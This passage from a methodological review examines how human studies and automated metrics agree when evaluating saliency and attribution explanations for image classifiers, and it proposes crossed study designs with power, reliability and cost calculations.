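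The band matched the true location exactly for one group. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped with the true location by 85, 70 or 55%. The bands otherwise looked alike. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

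| Overlap | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted significantly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%, and significantly worse with 70% than with 85%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues found no significant loss and could rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

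They interpret this as a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors matter little. But people with 70% overlap were already only 4.4 points above guessing, so a further loss of 10 points was hardly possible. The drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. A steady decline that stops at chance would fit the results equally well.

The experiment shows that the correctness of explanations can affect how well people predict a model's output when they have nothing else to go on. This may help explain the weak correlations in studies of photographs, where people can often recognise the object without the map. The experiment does not show that a small improvement in a faithfulness score helps people, because the comparison between 85% and 100% correctness was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, 28 of 51 people got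 fewer than 80% of the predictions right. The experiment had no group without explanations, so the poor results at 70% and 55% correctness could mean the bands were either useless or misleading.

### Ratings as a substitute for performance

People's ratings, the easiest human measure to collect, reflected these differences poorly. The share of people who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59% when the bands were exactly right and still 37% when the overlap was 55%. Ratings correlated with people's accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only at 0.28 to 0.43.

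The data in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) only partly support its hypothesis that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality, though the abstract presents this as a finding. Participants practised chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones that named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking the king and a rook at once. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

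Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups given useful explanations, empty explanations and none. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that reading the messages annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred each time one appeared. On later puzzles without help, the group with useful explanations scored significantly higher than the group with empty ones (0.129 against 0.102, on a score that rewards speed and few moves), but not significantly higher than the group with none (0.110). The satisfaction survey alone would not have shown this difference between useful and empty explanations. However, with about 30 people per group, a modest difference in satisfaction could also have gone undetected.

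Even if ratings are a poor guide to performance, automated metrics might predict the ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a different type of explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction, for instance that the model would have classified a mushroom as edible if it had no smell. 167 people rated 85 such explanations from models trained on data about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the ratings of accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction into one score and compared it with seven automated metrics.

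Over all 85 explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with this score, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the changed case is to real examples of its new class than to examples of other classes. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. The results also varied between datasets:

- For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes, among other metrics, correlated with some of the ratings at −0.38 to −0.64.
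- For obesity, several correlations were positive, at 0.37 to 0.52. One metric, the diversity of the changed features, had correlated negatively for mushrooms.
- For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes in the mushroom dataset and more informative explanations in the obesity dataset. However, on their scale 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no". If they used the ratings as collected, both preferences should be reversed, though they would still differ between the datasets.

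Combining metrics did not reliably help. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average every kind predicted the ratings of unseen explanations worse than guessing the mean rating. Each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, so this result rules out a very close relationship between metrics and ratings but not a moderate one.

### Which standard should count

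Some researchers hold that an explanation's faithfulness to the network must be judged separately from how clear people find it, since an attribution map can match human reasoning and still be wrong about the network. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists using human-annotated explanations as ground truth among the evaluation methods that involve a logic trap.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested explanations for correctness without human judges. In one experiment, the researchers randomly labelled reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in those labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A classifier trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, which was possible only if it used the articles. Attention weights are a common form of explanation for text, but the classifier's weights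 gave the articles 8.6% of the total, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. People would probably have preferred an explanation that highlighted words such as "excellent", although these had no connection with the labels.

The opposing view is that an explanation that helps nobody has failed, however faithful it is. Lu and colleagues argue that only people can judge whether something is interpretable for people. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but no one could understand it. They also accept that an explanation can be easy to understand and still mislead.

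The evidence supports continuing to test faithfulness separately, because some human measures can't detect when an explanation is unfaithful. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a map unrelated to the classifier served people about as well as Grad-CAM. Selecting methods by such a task, or by satisfaction, could reward explanations that misrepresent the model. But a good faithfulness score doesn't establish that a method is useful. Baer and colleagues similarly argue that automated metrics are still valuable but that researchers should check them against human results.

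Prediction tasks come closest to testing both whether an explanation is correct and whether people can understand it, since people usually need an explanation that is roughly right and understandable to succeed. For huskies and wolves, the map unrelated to the network had a lower utility than every real attribution method. But success does not prove understanding. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 23 people with fully correct explanations predicted at least 80% of the answers, but only 12 could describe the pattern.

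A failure to help people is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong, people may not understand it, or the task may need information that no map contains, as the task with the foxes probably did. Anyone who claims that an explanation doesn't help therefore has to specify which people and which task they mean. For example, a map that highlights "the" would not help a reader judge a review, but it would show a developer that the classifier had learned the wrong thing.

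## How to compare human and automated measures across models, methods, datasets and tasks

Müller and colleagues left it to future studies to find out how the agreement between human and automated measures varies with the network, explanation method, dataset and task. Nobody has yet varied all four in one study. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) gave people and a network the same masked pictures, produced by three methods. The methods could be ranked clearly by people's results but not by the network's accuracy, and the plain gradient was worst for people but sometimes best for the network. Because the study used only one network, we can't tell whether another network's results would have differed from people's in the same way.

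*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares records of where people looked with explanations of CNNs, transformers and Mamba networks, which process an image as a sequence without attention. But the way gaze was recorded differs between datasets, and one explanation method's maps could be compared only after their negative values were set to zero. Resemblance to gaze also doesn't show whether a map helps people do a task.

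### What to cross and what to hold fixed

To answer the question, a study has to cross the four factors, which means testing every combination of their levels. A small version could look like this:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T, EfficientViT-B2 |
| Method | Grad-CAM, XRAI, SmoothGrad, RISE |
| Dataset | Single objects, indoor scenes, generated pictures with a known cause |
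| Task | Recognise the picture, predict the network's answer, detect a bias |

All four methods run on all four networks, which are two CNNs and two transformers. One of the transformers uses linear attention, on which Grad-CAM failed in earlier tests. The networks all have roughly 24 to 29 million parameters, so size can't explain much of the difference between them.

Researchers should also train every network on each dataset with the same recipe and aim for similar accuracy. They would need at least two copies of each network, trained from different random starting weights, to separate the effects of architecture from those of the training run. The second copy requires no extra participants if half the people in each group see maps from one copy and half from the other. For the bias task, each network also needs a version trained on pictures with a planted shortcut, such as a coloured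 mark that reveals the class.

Results on tasks about the network depend on how often it is wrong, so every group should see the same share of wrong predictions. Otherwise, people could find one network harder to predict because it makes more mistakes, regardless of the maps.

A pilot study should determine how much of the image to show. With 5% of the image visible, the network in the segment experiments recognised no indoor scenes, which left nothing to compare with the human results. Both people and the networks should score well above chance but well below perfect at the chosen area. Every method should then use the same area, with a second area tested in a few combinations to check that the ranking doesn't depend on this choice.

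The maps should also be processed in the same way, including smoothing, colour scale and the treatment of negative values. Müller and colleagues, for example, smoothed XRAI's maps before selecting the top 5%, to make them comparable with the others. If a common rule puts one method at a disadvantage, as taking absolute values did for Integrated Gradients, that method's maps are worth scoring with and without the rule.

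Each combination of network, method, dataset and task is a cell of the design, and each cell needs several measurements:

- People's accuracy and response times, plus the accuracy of a control group that sees no map or, in the recognition task, a random part of the picture.
- A faithfulness score that doesn't depend on the network's confidence, such as the single-deletion score of Hesse and colleagues.
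- Localisation corrected for chance, and stability under small changes to the picture.
- The network's own accuracy at the recognition task, with the same answer options that people have.
- The reliability of each measure, for instance from the correlation between two random halves of the pictures or participants.

Without the last item, differences in measurement error can look like differences in agreement. If $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the reliabilities of the human and the automated measure, then

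$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_H\, r_A}$$

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 on two networks and the human measure has a reliability of 0.7 on both. If the automated measure has a reliability of 0.9 on one network and 0.5 on the other, the observed correlations will be about 0.63 and 0.47. Such a difference in reliability is plausible, because *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* found that the same metric ranked methods much more consistently on ResNet-50 than on VGG-11.

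### What 144 cells would cost

Four networks, four methods, three datasets and three tasks make 144 combinations. Automated measures are practical at this scale. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) reports experiments with ten methods, four architectures and three datasets. Only a few methods are slow enough to be a problem. At the speeds Nishankar and colleagues measured, making maps of 1,000 pictures on eight networks would take under three minutes with SmoothGrad and about a day with occlusion.

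Participants are the main expense. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per condition and paid each £3.00. At that rate, 144 cells would need 7,200 people and £21,600. A control group for every combination of network, dataset and task would add 36 cells, for a total of 9,000 people and £27,000, before platform fees and the cost of training the networks.

Researchers will also have to exclude some participants. Baer and colleagues excluded nobody, but Colin and colleagues kept 723 of 1,150 participants in a study that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes. That study aimed for 30 usable participants in each of eight conditions per dataset. At the same exclusion rate, researchers would need to recruit about 14,300 people to keep the 9,000.

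Whether 50 people per cell are enough depends on the size of the effect. With $n$ people per cell and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between people, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of

$$\delta = 2.49\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Baer and colleagues assumed σ = 17.3 percentage points, which gives δ = 8.6 points. In the group with fully correct explanations, σ was 23.7 points, which would raise δ to 11.8 points. Reducing δ to 8.6 points again would require about 94 people per cell.

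Interactions are harder to detect because they are differences between differences. Estimating how much XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM changes from one network to another takes four cell averages instead of two, so the 2 under the root becomes a 4. With σ = 17.3 and 50 people per cell, the smallest detectable change is 12.2 points. The largest effect in the segment experiments, a 17.7-point change in the gap between the two methods from objects to indoor scenes, would have been detectable, but a 5-point change in a single dataset and task would be too small to detect. In a fully crossed design, researchers can average the change over all nine combinations of dataset and task, which lowers the smallest detectable change to about 4 points.

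The recognition task can need far fewer people, because the same person can judge maps from all four methods. Müller and colleagues did this with only 24 people per experiment. With one group of 24 for each combination of network and dataset, the 48 recognition cells would take 288 people instead of 2,400. However, Müller and colleagues' participants saw parts of the same 60 pictures in all four blocks, so they may have recognised some from earlier blocks. Rotating the methods so that each person sees each picture only once would avoid this but leave fewer judgements per person. Prediction tasks need a separate group for each method, because people can't forget what they learned about the network from the first method's maps.

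### Why four methods are too few

Ranking four methods by human performance and by an automated score, then correlating the two rankings, cannot give a convincing result for any single combination of network, dataset and task. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, of which one matches the human ranking and one reverses it. The probability of a correlation of 1 or −1 by chance is therefore 2/24, or 1 in 12, which is above the usual 5% limit.

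| Methods | Chance of a perfect correlation, either direction | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 12 | Impossible |
| 5 | 1 in 60 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 in 360 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1 in 20,160 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 1 in 20 million | 0.62 |

The 144 cells give 36 such correlations. Averaging them helps, but less than if they were independent, because all 36 use the same four methods. If Grad-CAM happens to do well both with people and on the metric in every case, all 36 correlations will be high for that reason, and they will provide little evidence about a fifth method.

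How agreement differs between networks is also part of the question, and it is harder to estimate than average agreement. Correlations between unrelated rankings of $k$ methods have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k-1}$, which is 0.58 for four methods. Each network has nine correlations, one for each combination of dataset and task. With four methods, the averages for two networks would have to differ by more than roughly 0.53 to be distinguishable from chance, or by more than roughly 0.35 with eight methods. These thresholds are too low because they treat the nine correlations as independent.

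### The Friedman test and the critical difference

Benchmarks usually test rankings with the Friedman test, which Nishankar and colleagues applied to 11 methods on eight networks. For $k$ methods on $N$ networks, with $\bar R_j$ as the average rank of method $j$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

If the rankings are random, every average rank should be close to the middle, $(k+1)/2$, and the sum of squared distances from it should be small. Suppose four methods, each ranked on four networks, have average ranks of 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. The squared distances from 2.5 add up to 2.5, so χ² = 48/20 × 2.5 = 6. Random rankings would produce a value at least this high about one time in ten. If all four networks gave the same order, χ² would be 12, its maximum.

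A significant result means that some methods differ, but not which ones. The Nemenyi test then compares every pair. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ comes from a table and allows for the number of comparisons. For 11 methods, q is about 3.22, so with eight networks CD = 3.22 × √(132/48) = 5.34, which is why the benchmark could separate so few methods.

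The critical difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of networks. Reducing it to 2 ranks would take 3.22² × 132/(6 × 2²) ≈ 57 networks. Using fewer methods hardly helps. With four methods and eight networks, the critical difference is 1.66, which is still more than half the range of possible ranks, from 1 to 4.

Each network appears in nine of the 36 combinations of network, dataset and task, so the combinations aren't independent. Counting each one as a separate network would reduce the critical difference for four methods to 0.78, and the test would greatly overstate the significance of differences between methods.

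The Friedman test also treats any inconsistency between networks as noise, and here the inconsistency is what researchers want to measure.

### Splitting the variance

A mixed-effects model can estimate how much results vary across networks, methods, pictures and people. It is a regression that treats some effects as random draws from a wider population, and here those would be the effects of these four factors. The effects of the three tasks would be fixed, because researchers choose the tasks deliberately and three are too few to estimate a variance.

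To compare human and automated results in one model, researchers would put both on a common scale and add the type of measure as a further factor. The terms that bear on the question all involve the method:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Method | How far methods differ on average |
| Method × measure | How far people and the metric disagree about methods in general |
| Method × network | How far the ranking changes between networks in a way that both measures share |
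| Method × measure × network | How far the disagreement itself changes between networks |

The last term addresses the question for networks, and replacing "network" with "dataset" or "task" gives the corresponding terms for datasets and tasks. For methods, the individual method × measure effects show which ones people find more or less useful than the metric predicts.

Suppose these are XRAI's leads over Grad-CAM, in standard deviations:

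| | ResNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Automated metric | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People minus metric | 0.1 | −0.7 |

The metric is a good guide to which method people will do better with on the ResNet, but it ranks the wrong method higher on the Swin. The change from 0.1 to −0.7 is the three-way interaction. A study with one network would produce only one of these columns, so its conclusion about the metric would depend on which network it used.

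*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses the same kind of interaction to study the preferences of AI models, and turns it into a ratio. Applied to explanations, the ratio would be

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{method × measure × network}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{method × measure × network}} + \sigma^2_{\text{method × network}}}$$

A value near 0 would mean that when a network changes the ranking of methods, the change is the same in human and automated scores. A value near 1 would mean that the change depends on which scores are used. According to the study, such a share is also meaningless unless readers know what the same calculation gives when there is no effect. Researchers could estimate this baseline by simulating data without the three-way interaction and analysing them in the same way.

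Automated scores such as deletion do not change with the task, so any change between tasks in their agreement with human measures must come from the human measures. People also differ in ability, and a mixed-effects model can separate these differences from noise if each person answers many questions.

### More people or more networks?

Generalisability theory, which psychologists developed to find out how far a test score depends on the particular questions and examiners, uses the same variances to plan a study. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to AI agents. Their question was whether a ranking of language models would survive a change of tasks or of scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. For a ranking of explanation methods, a simple version with only networks and people is

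$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{M}}{\sigma^2_{M} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MN}}{n_N} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_N\, n_P}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between methods, $\sigma^2_{MN}$ is the variance of the method × network interaction, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance between people, with $n_N$ networks and $n_P$ people per cell. The main effect of the network is left out because it makes every method better or worse by the same amount, which doesn't change their ranking.

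Suppose the variances are 9, 16 and 300 squared percentage points, the last matching what Baer and colleagues assumed. Four networks with 50 people per cell give a reliability of 9/(9 + 4 + 1.5) = 0.62. An unlimited number of people would raise it only to 9/13 = 0.69. Eight networks with 25 people per cell need no more people and give 9/(9 + 2 + 1.5) = 0.72.

Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Because their benchmarks covered only two or three scaffolds each, adding any number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

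Reliability also depends on what is being ranked. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. Similarly, a hospital that will use one particular network needs to know which method is best on that network. The method × network interaction is part of what the hospital wants to measure, so it should pay for more people in the evaluation.

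The 144-cell design would estimate these variances very imprecisely. Even without measurement error, a variance estimated from four networks has a 95% interval from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of language model safety with four scaffolds and four benchmarks, had similarly imprecise results. Its reliability coefficient for ranking models was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, which covers most of the possible range. The small design is therefore best seen as a pilot that could detect large interactions but not measure them precisely.

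### Cheaper designs

In a **partially crossed** design, researchers can leave out some cells and spend the money on more networks and methods. They could test each of nine networks with all eight methods on two of the nine dataset-task combinations. That is 9 × 2 × 8 = 144 cells again, or 162 with control groups, costing about £24,300. The statistical model can still separate most of the effects if each combination is used for two networks and the shared combinations link all nine networks in one chain.

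Without such links, researchers can't separate the effect of the network from the effect of the dataset. This problem affects the two networks that Duan and colleagues tested only on aerial photographs. Hardy and colleagues point out that statistical assumptions can produce an estimate for unconnected parts of a comparison but can't replace the missing evidence.

Partial crossing gives a better estimate of how much agreement varies across networks in general, but a worse comparison of any particular two. Each network now has only two correlations, so two networks would have to differ by about 0.74 to be told apart. The design also can't show whether a network's effect depends on the dataset and task together. The better general estimate seems worth these losses for the question Müller and colleagues asked.

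**Screening with automated metrics.** Researchers usually propose computing metrics for many methods and testing only the highest-scoring ones on people. This saves money but could remove the most useful method. In the crowd study by Lu and colleagues, for example, Grad-CAM ranked first with people and last on the deletion metric. Small differences in a metric may also not matter, since even raising correctness from 85% to 100% had no conclusive effect in the study by Baer and colleagues.

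Screening is even less suitable for a study of agreement, because researchers can't tell from methods with similar scores whether higher scores go with better human performance. They should choose methods from the whole range of scores. They can also use the automated results to find the cells where rankings change most between networks, then test those cells and a random sample of the others on people. Without the random sample, the extreme cells would distort the estimate of average agreement.

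**Simulated users.** *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to do the same tasks as people and used the algorithms' performance to pick promising explanations. It compared the results with user studies, including two new ones with 20 people per explanation type. *ConSim* (2025) used language models in place of people, but stressed that this doesn't replace human studies. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compared 14 models that can process images with five human studies, and examined how agreement varied with the model and the task.

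A simulated user can get people's scores wrong and still rank methods correctly, for example if it scores 10 points higher than people with every method. But if it scores 10 points higher with method A and matches people with method B, it will rank A above B even where people do 5 points better with B. Its errors therefore have to be similar across methods, and a check on one network doesn't guarantee this on another. Some combinations of method, dataset and task would still have to be tested with people on every network.

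Anyone who trains an automated measure to predict human results should test it on networks left out of the training. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) provides data for a related problem, with human results for 767 units in nine vision models. It notes that a measure meant for new models needs a different data split from one meant for a single model.

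When researchers generate synthetic images and the rule that determines their class, they can check an explanation directly against that rule, without deletion scores. They can also set how correct the explanation is, as Baer and colleagues did, and measure how strongly people respond. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's correctness separately, to see whether people notice when an accurate explanation shows that the AI uses a bad rule.

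The drawback is that real methods produce scattered noise, coarse patches or outlines instead of a neatly shifted band. A trained network may also reach high accuracy on synthetic data without using the intended feature, so researchers need to remove that feature and check that the predictions fail, as Siegel and colleagues did with brain scans. Synthetic data can't replace the other two datasets, but including them lets researchers tell whether people and a metric disagree because the metric is wrong or because people can't use a correct map.

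### What a study with one network can claim

Most researchers will still have one network and a limited budget. Their studies can compare methods on that network, for the kinds of picture, task and people they sampled. They can't show that a method is better for CNNs as a class, or that a metric predicts human performance in general, however many people took part.

One network is enough to refute a general claim. Müller and colleagues used only a ResNet-152 to show that neither Grad-CAM nor XRAI is always easier for people to interpret. Researchers can also argue that a result should extend to certain other networks if they know why it occurred. For instance, Grad-CAM's derivation applies to any CNN that averages its last features before computing the class scores. Researchers should label such an extension as a prediction for others to test.

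Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It asks for:

1. the network, its training and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the map was processed for display
3. the baseline
4. how the method represents missing features
5. the path or sampling procedure
6. which mathematical guarantees hold
7. the number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty
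8. the result of a sanity check, such as scrambling the network's weights
9. at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability
10. known failure modes that could apply

Reporting the second item on the checklist would be enough to resolve several puzzles in published benchmarks, where absolute values or smoothing may have changed a ranking. But the checklist covers only attributions, so a study that also measures human performance should add who took part, what they had to do, what the control group saw, how much of each picture was visible, how reliable each measure was, and how many trained copies of the network were used, even if there was only one.

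The most useful addition is the raw data: the maps, the automated scores for each picture and each participant's answers. If several groups each used a different network but the same pictures and at least two of the same methods, their studies could be combined into a partly crossed design that none of them could run alone.
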